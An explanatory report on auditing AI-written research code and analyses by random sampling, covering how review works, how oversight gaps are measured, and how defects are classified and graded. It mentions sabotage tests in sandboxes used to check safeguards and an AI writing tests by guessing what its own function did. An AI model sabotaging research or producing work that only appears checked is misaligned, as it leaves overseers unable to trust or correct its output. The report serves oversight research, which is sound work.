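# Auditing AI-Generated Research Code and Analyses by Random Sampling: Defect Types, Severity and When Defects Are Found

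## How AI-generated research work is reviewed, and what counts as a defect

In an audit by random sampling, an auditor closely examines a randomly chosen part of a large body of work and infers what the rest is probably like. Tax offices and factories have long used this method, but applying it to research done by AI systems is a new idea. At the companies that build AI, these systems now write most of the code and run a growing share of the experiments, while the people who check the results read no faster than before.

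The audit samples R&D outputs, which are finished pieces of research or engineering work, such as a code change, a data analysis, or the log of an AI system that monitored a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). The auditor searches each output for defects and records how serious each defect is and when someone first found it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed retrospectives of this general kind as one measure of whether human oversight is keeping up. Such an audit tests the ordinary checks on this work.

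### One code change, from request to use

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher asks an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, for code that splits a collection of maths problems into a training set and a test set. The researcher has forgotten that the collection contains several reworded versions of many of the problems and doesn't mention this in the request, so the work has a defect before the agent writes any code.

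The agent writes a few lines that randomly assign each problem to one part or the other. It also writes tests, which confirm that the two parts have the right sizes and that no problem is in both. What happens next varies between companies. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes one company's process in unusual detail, that of the Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code. Claude runs the tests and the build before anyone else looks at the change, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first agent's work. These checks would normally catch a crash or a typing error. The reworded problems get through because the tests compare exact text and, like the request, don't account for rewording.

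The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase. A fixed set of automated tests runs, and any failure blocks the merge. On the Claude Code team, several AI reviewers look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security holes. A classifier then rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the codebase always require a person's approval. In July, Cat Wu of the same team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a human code owner reviews every change to the core of the product, and that changes to the outer layers increasingly get only AI review.

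A human reviewer might catch the problem in seconds if they know the maths collection, but otherwise they will see short, tidy code that passes its tests.

Review can also add defects, because each repair made after a failed test or a reviewer's objection is new code. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly makes these repairs (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review in a night, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The developer who blogs as paddo had a similar loop in his own project and suspected that some of the bugs in later rounds came from earlier fixes. His *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

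After approval, the change enters a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the newest version of the codebase because two changes that work separately can break each other. Engineers then release a product feature to employees first and to customers gradually, watching for trouble, and can undo the release quickly. These steps work well for faults that users notice, but the code that splits the maths problems has no such users. For research purposes, it enters production use when somebody trains a model with it and relies on the score.

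### Analyses and training runs

A data analysis gets fewer checks. Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of two training recipes gave the better model. The agent gathers result files, discards some, computes averages, draws a chart and writes a paragraph. It may have discarded the runs that crashed, most of which belonged to one recipe. It may have averaged the wrong column, or the arithmetic may be right but the paragraph may claim more than the numbers support. Often there is no pull request or test suite, and a colleague reviews the analysis only by reading the paragraph and looking at the chart. Nobody may ever read the script, which is where the error is. If anyone finds the defect, it is when they try to reproduce the result, or build on it and get nonsense.

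An agent monitoring a large training run, which can last weeks, has to decide from a steady stream of measurements whether a fluctuation is harmless, whether to restart from a saved state, and when to alert a person. Chan and colleagues described this work as a matter of heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, and wrote in March 2026 that data on how well AI does it remained limited. Some failures are obvious. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. But if an agent logs a slow drift in the measurements as "normal", no crash alerts anyone to the problem, and a reviewer can find it only by comparing the log with the raw record of the run.

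### Defect, severity, discovery stage

A defect, then, is a bug, error, security weakness, misconfiguration or unsupported conclusion in an R&D output. The definition is broad on purpose: a sentence that overstates a result counts, even if every line of the code behind it is correct. (Finer classifications exist, and matter once an auditor has to count.)

Severity is how much harm a defect does or could do, graded on a fixed scale. If a chart shows test error but its axis is labelled "training error", the defect is minor as long as the text beside it describes the numbers correctly, because a reader loses only about five minutes. The split maths problems are a severe case of leakage, where test data gets into the training data. The size of the mistake in the code is a poor guide to severity. Swapping two names in a chart's legend is as small a mistake as the wrong axis label, but it may lead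 a team to pick the wrong model.

The leak also shows how research code can do harm without crashing. Suppose the new model solves 70% of problems it has not met before. One fifth of the test problems have a reworded twin in the training set, and the model solves all of those, so its measured score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100, or 76%. An older model scored 73% on a clean test, so the new one appears to be three points better when it is actually three points worse. The team adopts its recipe and bases the next experiments on it, and no program has reported an error. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws that get into a trained model are costly to repair, because the model has to be retrained, and may be impossible to detect.

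A defect's discovery stage is when someone finds it: during review, after review but before production use, or after production use has begun. An escaped defect is one that ordinary review did not catch, where ordinary review means whatever checking the output got in daily work, from people, AI reviewers or both. Software teams often reserve the term for defects that reach production. The wider sense suits research better, because a leak that a colleague notices by chance the day before the training run has still got past the reviewers. Some escaped defects have no discovery stage yet because nobody has found them.

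### How much there is to review

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's amended securities filing, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic says Claude's share of merged code was over 80% in May 2026 and in the low single digits before February 2025. The most recent figure for OpenAI and Google is from October 2026, when Bodkin and colleagues wrote that all three companies report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues had cited 50% for Google. These are the companies' own counts, and "contributions", "merged code" and "new code" may not measure the same thing, so small differences between the companies mean little.

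Code is the best-measured part of AI-generated research work, but not the only part. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). On the scale the company used, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observed that a person can do all three without understanding the output.

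The volume has grown along with the share. By the filing's figures, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic (2026), in a post on its source control system, reported around 2,500 merged changes per day in May and over 30,000 in September. The September figure looks more like a peak than an average, since Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, described the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day early in the month and a high of 30,401 on the ninth. Even at 17,000, spending ten minutes on each change, which is too little for a close reading of anything complicated, would take about 2,800 hours a day, or the full working day of about 350 people. Wang called line-by-line manual review at this pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible". Bodkin and colleagues quoted Daniel Selsam,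 a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Review capacity is also short outside AI companies. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that developers each open at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests have grown in size. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and profits if managers believe that human reviewers cannot cope. The same caution applies to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March announcement of a review product, which states that many pull requests "get skims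 rather than deep reads". Gergely, who has no such product to sell, supports the general picture, writing in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in January 2026 engineering directors began to talk of review as the new bottleneck.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. An auditor therefore can't tell from a record marked "reviewed by a human" how closely the code was examined. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, here meaning only defects that reach production, so most respondents' organisations could not tell whether their review has got worse.

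In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. AI reviews can miss serious bugs. In five weeks of his own logs, paddo found 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them the second model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. He cautioned that these numbers are rough, because 12 of the 29 cases came from one large pull request and some of the bugs may have been introduced between the two reviews. The cases show that even a competent AI review can miss a serious defect, but they don't measure how often that happens across a whole codebase.

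### Why a random sample

A company can't work out how often defects occur from its bug reports, because a report exists only if someone noticed a defect and wrote it down. Reports therefore overrepresent crashes and include almost no quiet errors like the leaked maths problems. They also have no denominator. If reports double in a quarter, the code may have got worse, there may be twice as much of it, or people may have started looking harder. Even careful studies have the same limit if they start from known failures. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That finding covers only bugs that caused incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many defects in merged code have caused none so far.

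In a random sample, chance decides which outputs the auditor examines, regardless of whether anyone has complained about them. The share of defective outputs in the sample is therefore a fair estimate of the share in the whole. Suppose auditors randomly draw 200 of a quarter's merged changes and find a serious escaped defect in ten. The estimate is 5%, and the true figure plausibly lies between about 3% and 9%. That range depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the quarter produced twenty thousand changes or two million, so the sample doesn't need to grow when output grows tenfold. If auditors search a second sample just as hard the next quarter, they can compare the two rates. Auditors miss some defects too, so the 5% estimates the rate of serious defects that a careful second look can find, and the real rate may be higher.

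## The GovAI proposal for oversight retrospectives

In a March 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Chan and colleagues wanted to know how far AI has taken over AI research and how that affects human oversight. The available data, mostly benchmark scores, gave little information about oversight, such as how often AI errors get past human review. They proposed fourteen metrics to fill such gaps, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, organisational data and daily operations. Metric #9, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", is one of the operational metrics.

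### The record and the two figures

For each AI-generated output in the retrospective, a company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI systems helped with that review, what defects it had, when someone discovered them, and how severe they were. Chan and colleagues suggest using random subsets of pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs of how a training run was monitored. The record for the pull request that splits the maths problems might look like this, with invented details.

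| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Pull request: code that splits a collection of maths problems into a training set and a test set. An agent wrote all of it. |
| Human review | One researcher read the change for four minutes and approved it. |
| AI help with the review | Two AI reviewers read the change first, and the researcher saw their comments. |
| First defect | A log message gives the wrong size for the test set. Severity: minor. An AI reviewer found it during review, 20 minutes after the pull request opened. |
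| Second defect | Reworded versions of the same problems are in both sets. Severity: severe. A colleague found it after production use had begun, 24 days after the pull request opened. |

The company would use many such records to compute, for each grade of severity, the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to discover. This pull request would count once among outputs with a minor defect, discovered after 20 minutes, and once among those with a severe defect, discovered after 24 days. Averaging the two times would give about 12 days, which is far from both.

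The date of the retrospective also matters. On day ten, this record would have contained one minor defect, caught in review, and the reviewers would have seemed to be doing well. Recent outputs will usually look better than old ones because there has been less time to find their defects, so a fair comparison between quarters counts only the defects found within the same period for each output, say ninety days.

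Chan and colleagues rely on a company's existing processes, such as testing, review and monitoring, to find defects. They don't explicitly ask for a fresh search of the sampled outputs, which an audit would add, so some of the randomly chosen outputs may have been checked more thoroughly than others.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

The paper defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by checking outputs for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide oversight, which includes expertise, reviewers' time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much oversight takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight.

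The paper sets no unit for these quantities, but they can be measured in hours of competent review. Suppose a team's outputs need 100 hours of review a week, and its reviewers have 60 hours available but spend only 40. The gap between needed and achieved oversight is 60 hours. Adding reviewers would not narrow it if they also spent their time on something else. Chan and colleagues distinguish capacity from achieved oversight because an organisation may forgo oversight it could provide, to save money or through negligence.

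Automation could raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Demand rises if agents produce more work, make more mistakes than people do, or contribute to higher-stakes decisions, and it falls if they make fewer mistakes. Capacity grows when agents take over routine coding and leave researchers more time for review, or when AI tools do part of the checking. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. But capacity could fall if the company employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the hands-on knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Researchers may also spend the time they save on making models more capable, which could raise demand.

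Most of the evidence on whether the gap is widening or narrowing is opinion and anecdote. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The discussions supported the expectation that human oversight would decline, because automated research would leave less time for review and fewer results that people can read, while competition pushed companies to move fast. By June 2026 human code review had become the constraint on development inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, as writing that staff now have little choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first copy's output. He thought people were still reading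 the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

However, many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was noticeably worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, according to Gaugr, a company blog that summarised Anthropic's June report. If they are right, each change needs less checking than before, although there are far more changes.

Metric #9 would replace some of this opinion with counts. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the entries about review track achieved oversight. The frequency of defects tracks the gap and, indirectly, demand, though it tracks demand only if the level of oversight stays constant. The metric doesn't measure capacity, for which they propose other tests, such as instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox and counting how often the company's safeguards catch the sabotage.

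The level of oversight is unlikely to stay constant. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to say. Still, a company that sees more defects while comments per line are falling can't assume that the agents alone are responsible.

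### What a rising defect count means

Chan and colleagues write, without qualification, that more frequent defects would suggest a wider oversight gap. The claim needs a qualification because the number of defects found also depends on how well people look for them.

For the same number of defects found, the number that escaped can vary widely depending on reviewer sensitivity, the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. If reviewers with sensitivity s find F defects, then F/s were present and F × (1 − s)/s escaped. One defect escapes for every four found at a sensitivity of 80%, one for every one found at 50%, and three for every one found at 25%.

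Suppose 100 outputs sampled in one quarter contain ten serious defects, and reviewers find five of them. In the next quarter, reviewers may find more or fewer defects, and their review may be more or less sensitive.

| Defects found in review | Review | Possible next quarter | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Weaker | 20 present, 8 found, 12 escape | Certainly more |
| Fewer | Stronger | 4 present, 3 found, 1 escapes | Certainly fewer |
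| More | Stronger | 10 present, 8 found, 2 escape; or 20 present, 12 found, 8 escape | More or fewer |
| Fewer | Weaker | 10 present, 3 found, 7 escape; or 5 present, 2 found, 3 escape | More or fewer |

If review gets weaker but finds more defects, the outputs must contain more defects and a larger share of them must be getting through, so the company knows that escaped defects have increased. By the same reasoning, they have decreased if review gets stronger but finds fewer. If review gets stronger and finds more, or gets weaker and finds fewer, the company can't tell from the count whether escaped defects have increased. The gap may even have narrowed when the count rises, because stronger review can find more defects while letting fewer through.

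A falling defect count under weaker review is a likely case and the easiest to misread, because it looks like progress on a chart. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people who repeatedly see an agent succeed become complacent and stop noticing its failures. A team could then find fewer defects partly because its agents had improved and partly because its reviewers had stopped reading, and the count would not show how much each contributed. Passi and Singh also argue that a person in the workflow provides oversight only if that person has enough knowledge, visibility and control to act in time. A team could therefore mark more outputs "human review" without reviewing them more effectively.

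Better reviewing tools can raise the number of defects found without any change in the code. After a bug made Claude Code forgetful, Anthropic ran two versions of its AI reviewer on the pull requests that had caused it. According to *The Latticework* (2026), a commentary on the episode, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code from all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. A retrospective that switched from the older model to the newer one would have recorded one more defect in the same code. This was a single bug, so it can't show how large the effect is across a codebase.

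Knowing the stage at which each defect was found helps settle the unclear cases. If the agents' work is no worse and review has improved, more defects turn up during review and fewer turn up later. If the work has got worse and review is unchanged, both numbers rise. For example, if Anthropic's automated reviewer had been in place before the claude.ai incidents, the total number of known bugs would have been the same, but about a third would have been found at an earlier stage. The weakness of this test is that defects missed in review take weeks or months to surface, and some are never found.

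An audit gives a more direct answer because it counts escaped defects, as long as the auditors keep the same instructions, time per output and tools from quarter to quarter. If they switch to a better AI reviewer halfway through, the original ambiguity returns. To avoid this, they can run both reviewers on the same sample for a quarter to see how much of the change comes from the tool. They can also measure sensitivity directly by using a known number of planted defects.

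In their summary of the metric, Chan and colleagues also mention splitting the share of defective outputs by level of oversight. This comparison can mislead because teams like the one behind Claude Code send riskier changes to more reviewers. Closely reviewed changes may then have more known defects than lightly reviewed ones, both because they are harder and because more people looked. Readers could wrongly conclude that review causes defects. The comparison is fairer among changes of similar risk.

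A share also does not show growth in volume. If 2% of merged changes contain a serious escaped defect, a company that merges 2,500 changes a day adds 50 such defects daily, and at 17,000 a day it adds 340. The people who find and repair the defects then have almost seven times as much work, even though the share is unchanged. Since the paper lists volume as a source of oversight demand, a company should publish the number of outputs next to the share.

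Chan and colleagues say that their metrics work best in combination. They give the example of a rise in defects together with a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions, which would be more worrying than either alone. The entries on human and AI review also provide some of the information missing from a bare count. Inferring a wider gap is reasonable when those entries show steady review, or when a separate audit finds more escaped defects.

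### Why it takes the most effort

Chan and colleagues judge that oversight retrospectives require the most effort of the metrics they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. They suggest starting with easier ones: surveys on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. A retrospective requires a system for tracking and tagging outputs, regular analysis, and people who can judge whether something is a defect.

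That judgement is relatively easy for code. In scientific work, reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect, and they may not discover an error until long after publication. Suppose an agent compares two training recipes using three runs of each and concludes that the first is better. One auditor may call the conclusion unsupported, while another may point out that each run is expensive and that three is normal in the field. If such comparisons are common, this disagreement could double the reported share of defective analyses. Companies can write down their criteria and have two auditors judge the same outputs separately, but they will still have to report how often the auditors disagree.

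Companies are also hard to compare because their definitions may differ. One may count a quick glance as human review while another requires a detailed audit, and they may also disagree on what counts as a defect. A company with a broad definition of a defect and diligent auditors would look worse than a careless competitor. The trend within one company is more informative, as long as the company keeps its definitions fixed.

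Existing tests and review habits may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would bias any comparison between AI and human work. For example, an experienced reviewer may have learned to slow down at clumsy code because it often meant that the colleague who wrote it was unsure. An agent can make a serious mistake in tidy code accompanied by a confident explanation. If reviewers miss more of the AI's errors, the comparison will understate how many defects AI-generated outputs have relative to human ones.

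Companies also have reasons to keep the results private. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of Metric #9 as moderate to high, because it could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. They suggest sharing some metrics only with governments or third-party auditors, but Metric #9 is not among the four they name as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. It does not include a defect rate for research outputs.

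Outside evaluators can check figures that a company might be tempted to soften, but they may not be free to publish what they see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That reason applies less to a defect rate, which would give competitors little technical help. A company would more likely withhold a defect rate to avoid embarrassment, which is a weaker reason for secrecy.

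Even complete and honestly reported figures can reveal a problem late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time left to act once a trend looks worrying. Bodkin and colleagues object that the metric has no threshold for action.

### Labelling AI-written code

A retrospective on AI-generated outputs also has to identify which outputs AI generated. Much work is mixed. For example, an agent may draft a function, a researcher may rewrite half of it, and another agent may later fix a bug. Ordinary version control doesn't track this. According to Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), git blame, the standard command for tracing a line's history, can show that a line has changed, but not whether a person, an AI system or both changed it.

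Chan and colleagues point to one possible remedy, *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company that makes the AI code editor Cursor. A coding tool that follows the standard saves a small record with each contribution, listing the files involved and ranges of lines within each file. Each range can carry a label (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the name of the model, and a link to the conversation that produced the code. In one of Cursor's sample records, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote lines 42 to 67 of one file and GPT-4o wrote lines 10 to 25 of another.

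Line numbers shift when somebody edits the file above them, so the record also identifies the revision they refer to. To find out who wrote a line in the current file, an auditor uses git blame to find the revision that last changed it, then opens the record for that revision and looks for the range that contains the line. The record can also include a hash for a range, a short code computed from its text, which lets a tool recognise the passage after somebody has moved it.

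The "mixed" label covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI system edited, whether the edit changed one word or nearly everything. Cursor leaves open where to store the records and how to handle merges and rebases, which combine or rewrite the history of the code. A rebase can give a revision a new identifier and leave the record pointing to the old one. In April 2026 Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, saw early interest from teams but put the standard in its "Assess" category.

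*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), a February draft, combines labels of this kind with a record of the agent's session. For an audit, the session record may be more useful than the label, especially at a company where AI writes nearly all the code and the label hardly ever varies. In the maths example, an auditor who reads the request as well as the code can see that the researcher never mentioned the reworded versions, instead of having to work out from the code alone that something was missing.

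Cursor excludes quality assessment from the standard, which also has no dedicated field for review. A company could add the reviewer's name and the minutes spent reviewing as custom metadata, or link each record to its pull request system, which already holds approvals and their times.

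## Classifying defects in AI-written code by type and severity

Auditors have to sort defects by type and severity to notice changes that don't affect the total. For example, an audit could find 40 defects in each of two quarters, mostly mislabelled charts in the first and mostly leaked test data in the second. Software engineers have sorted defects this way for decades, and their older schemes already record separately what is wrong, where it entered the work and which activity found it.

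### Schemes from before AI-written code

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) described a scheme that IBM was testing on its own products. Whoever corrects a defect picks one of eight types according to what the correction changed. If it changed a few lines that gave a variable the wrong starting value, the type is "assignment". If a significant capability is missing or wrong and needs a formal design change, the type is "function". The other types are interface, checking, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. Recording all this took programmers four minutes at most.

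IBM then used the defect's type to infer the stage at which it had probably entered. A function defect points to the high-level design, even if it turns up only in the last round of testing. Chillarege and colleagues didn't want to ask programmers where a defect entered, because programmers know what they corrected but can offer only an opinion about its origin. IBM separately recorded the stage at which somebody found the defect and the trigger, which is the condition that exposed it, such as a heavy workload. In one troubled project, function defects had grown to almost half of the total by the final period of testing, when few should have been left. In hindsight, the team needed another design review more than it needed more intensive testing.

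The *IEEE Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (IEEE, 2010) gives each of these facts its own field. "Type" is the kind of defect, such as logic or data, and "mode" is whether something is wrong, missing or extra. "Insertion activity" is the work during which the defect entered, and "detection activity" is the work during which someone found it. For the leaked maths problems, the mode would be "missing" and the insertion activity "requirements", because the researcher's request left out the reworded versions. The standard also records severity, the worst failure a defect could cause or did cause, separately from the probability of repeated failures and the priority of fixing the defect. IEEE has listed the standard as inactive since March 2020, but a retrospective still needs most of these fields.

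Neither scheme has a category for mistakes in how a model learns. Alannsary (2025), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, added one to IBM's scheme. AIODC records whether a defect lies in the training or test data ("Data"), in the training process ("Learning"), in the model's inference or decisions ("Thinking"), or in none of these. The leaked maths problems would count as "Data". AIODC covers defects in AI systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so it suits companies whose agents write training code. Two annotators used it to classify 42 bugs involving Keras, a software library for building neural networks: 18 under Learning, 14 under Thinking, two under Data and eight unrelated to AI.

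AIODC also adds a "catastrophic" grade above the four older severity grades. Nine of the 42 bugs received it and none received the lowest grade, although Alannsary rated Keras as only moderately critical. One of his examples of irreversible damage is a wrong loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that makes a model diverge permanently. But a team can usually correct the function and retrain the model, so another grader might call the damage expensive but reversible.

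### Defects that developers blame on AI

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that developers attribute to AI tools in real projects. They searched public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (saved code changes) with messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a problem. The search returned 914 candidates, of which 131 were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates, leaving 715 to judge.

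Only 230 were real cases. Another 485 were false positives, which is 53% of all candidates and 68% of those the researchers could judge. In a message such as "fix issues reported by Copilot", for instance, the AI tool found the problem rather than caused it. The researchers also rejected ambiguous messages unless the project's history made the meaning clear. A company that counted AI-caused defects by searching its commit messages without reading them could therefore get about three times the number that the messages actually describe, and it would still miss the defects that nobody mentions.

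The researchers also read 299 conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised to a developer, and found 453 exchanges that concerned a real coding mistake. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. Two assessors judged each item separately, and two more researchers settled disagreements. The commits yielded 51 types of issue, the conversations added 25 and the interviews added 11, making 87 types in eight branches.

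The largest branch, functional correctness, contains 38.8% of the cases. In one, Copilot updated a project to a newer version of OpenSSL, a security library, but invented the checksum that verifies the download, so the script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. In another, Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically, which nobody had asked for.

About a quarter of the cases are build, compilation and static errors, which stop the code from building or running. Many are calls to functions that don't exist. In one conversation, ChatGPT called a made-up function, proposed several replacements that also failed, and then repeated a version of the original mistake.

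Maintainability and readability account for 11.8%. Half of the people interviewed complained of duplicated code, and one developer found that the model had rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere in the project. The remaining branches are user interface, configuration, performance, testing and documentation. Testing accounts for only 4%, but it matters for oversight because tests are often the first check on AI-written code. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote tests for a function by guessing what it did, although it had written the function a few messages earlier.

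The most common single type is an incorrect algorithm or strategy, with 71 cases, closely followed by calls to functions or attributes that don't exist. Missed edge cases and partly implemented features come next, with 44 cases each.

These frequencies depend heavily on when people found the defects. Of the 71 wrong algorithms, 54 come from conversations and only seven from commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Inadequate error handling has the opposite pattern, with 12 cases in commits and one in conversations, likely because such code works until something fails, which may be long after the conversation has ended. A retrospective should therefore break down defect types by discovery stage. Otherwise, if a company starts catching defects earlier, its agents could seem to have started making different mistakes.

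Where the cause was clear, Tufano and colleagues attributed 116 issues to the model, for reasons such as losing track of a long conversation, and 70 to the developer's prompt. Of those 70, 43 came from incomplete requirements, as did the leaked maths problems. An auditor who records only "AI-written" would blame the agent even for defects caused by the prompt.

The taxonomy has gaps for research code. The closest type to the leaked maths problems is "duplicate handling error", which has only one case, and no type covers a conclusion that overstates the results. The frequencies are also becoming dated. The commits end in October 2025, and in the conversations a person often had to run ChatGPT's code and report the error. An agent that runs its own code before opening a pull request should catch most calls to functions that don't exist. Wrong algorithms and missed edge cases are harder to catch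 this way, so they probably make up a larger share of the defects that reach reviewers now.

### Labels for impact and severity

Tufano and colleagues did not grade severity, but *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) does, for the defects in a benchmark that tests AI code reviewers. The best reviewer found about a third of them. The defects come from open-source Python projects, and the researchers did not select them for being AI-written. Each defect has three labels. Category is the kind of mistake, such as structural (errors in logic and control flow), data or concurrency. Impact is the quality that suffers, such as reliability, security or functional suitability (doing what the software is supposed to do). Severity is low, medium or high.

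An invented defect helps compare this with the taxonomy. An agent writes a script that tests a model on 500 problems. When the model runs out of time on a problem, the script catches the error and leaves that problem out of the average. The model finishes 400 problems and solves 300 of them. The script reports 75%, but the team counts an unfinished problem as a failure, so the score should be 60%.

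| | Taxonomy of Tufano and colleagues | CR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Functional correctness, robustness, inadequate error handling | Category: structural |
| What suffers | No label | Impact: functional suitability |
| How bad it is | No label | Severity: medium or high |

The taxonomy's label is more useful for preventing the defect, because the team would know from it to look at how its agents handle errors. CR-Bench's category is much coarser. Structural defects make up 82.8% of the benchmark's 174-defect verified subset, so a company with a similar mix would learn little from tracking that label. But CR-Bench labels impact and severity, which the taxonomy does not. Neither scheme has a field for the stage at which a defect was found, so an auditor would have to add one.

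The severity of the invented defect is hard to settle. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned CR-Bench's labels, following a prompt that defines severity by the effect on the running program. "High" means that core functionality is broken or the system is unusable in common situations, and "medium" means partial malfunction or degraded behaviour. The defect could be medium because the script runs to the end and most of it works, or high because the script's only purpose is to produce a score and the score is wrong. The leaked maths problems could even be graded "low", because the prompt lists "test-only failures" there, yet that leak led a team to adopt the worse of two training recipes. A scale built for software products can therefore seriously underrate defects in research code.

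The prompt also has a "critical" grade for crashes and data loss, which is not in the three-grade scale in Pereira and colleagues' paper. Graders who used the prompt could grade the same defect differently from graders who used the paper.

### How often graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of defects that two graders grade the same. This can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance, especially when most defects fall into one grade. If two graders each label a random 95% of defects "not severe", they will agree on about 90% of defects.

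Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people grade the same 100 defects.

| | Second grader: severe | Second grader: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: severe | 15 | 5 |
| First grader: not severe | 15 | 65 |

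They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 defects, so p is 0.80. The first grader calls 20% of the defects severe and the second calls 30% severe. If they had assigned grades at random at those rates, they would both have said "severe" for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of defects and "not severe" for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so c is 0.62. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

A real audit had almost the same result. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, used Claude to audit 7,152 lines of written instructions for a group of AI agents. The audit found 51 defects, such as one agent producing a field called "priority_score" while the next agent expected "fix_priority". Calboreanu labeled all 51 by category and severity. He then gave descriptions of 18 of them, without his labels, to four language models from different companies and used the models' most common answer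 as the second label. Kappa was 0.80 for category but only 0.46 for severity, where the two labels matched on 13 of the 18 defects.

The severity figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 (almost no agreement beyond chance) to 0.811 (very good agreement). It also compares one person with a panel of models, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree. This version of kappa treats a disagreement between "medium" and "high" as equal to one between "low" and "high", which exaggerates small disagreements. Still, the result fits the general experience that people agree more easily on what a defect is than on how much it matters.

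Alannsary's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82, but he reported only one figure for the whole annotation, so agreement could have been excellent on the AI labels and mediocre on severity.

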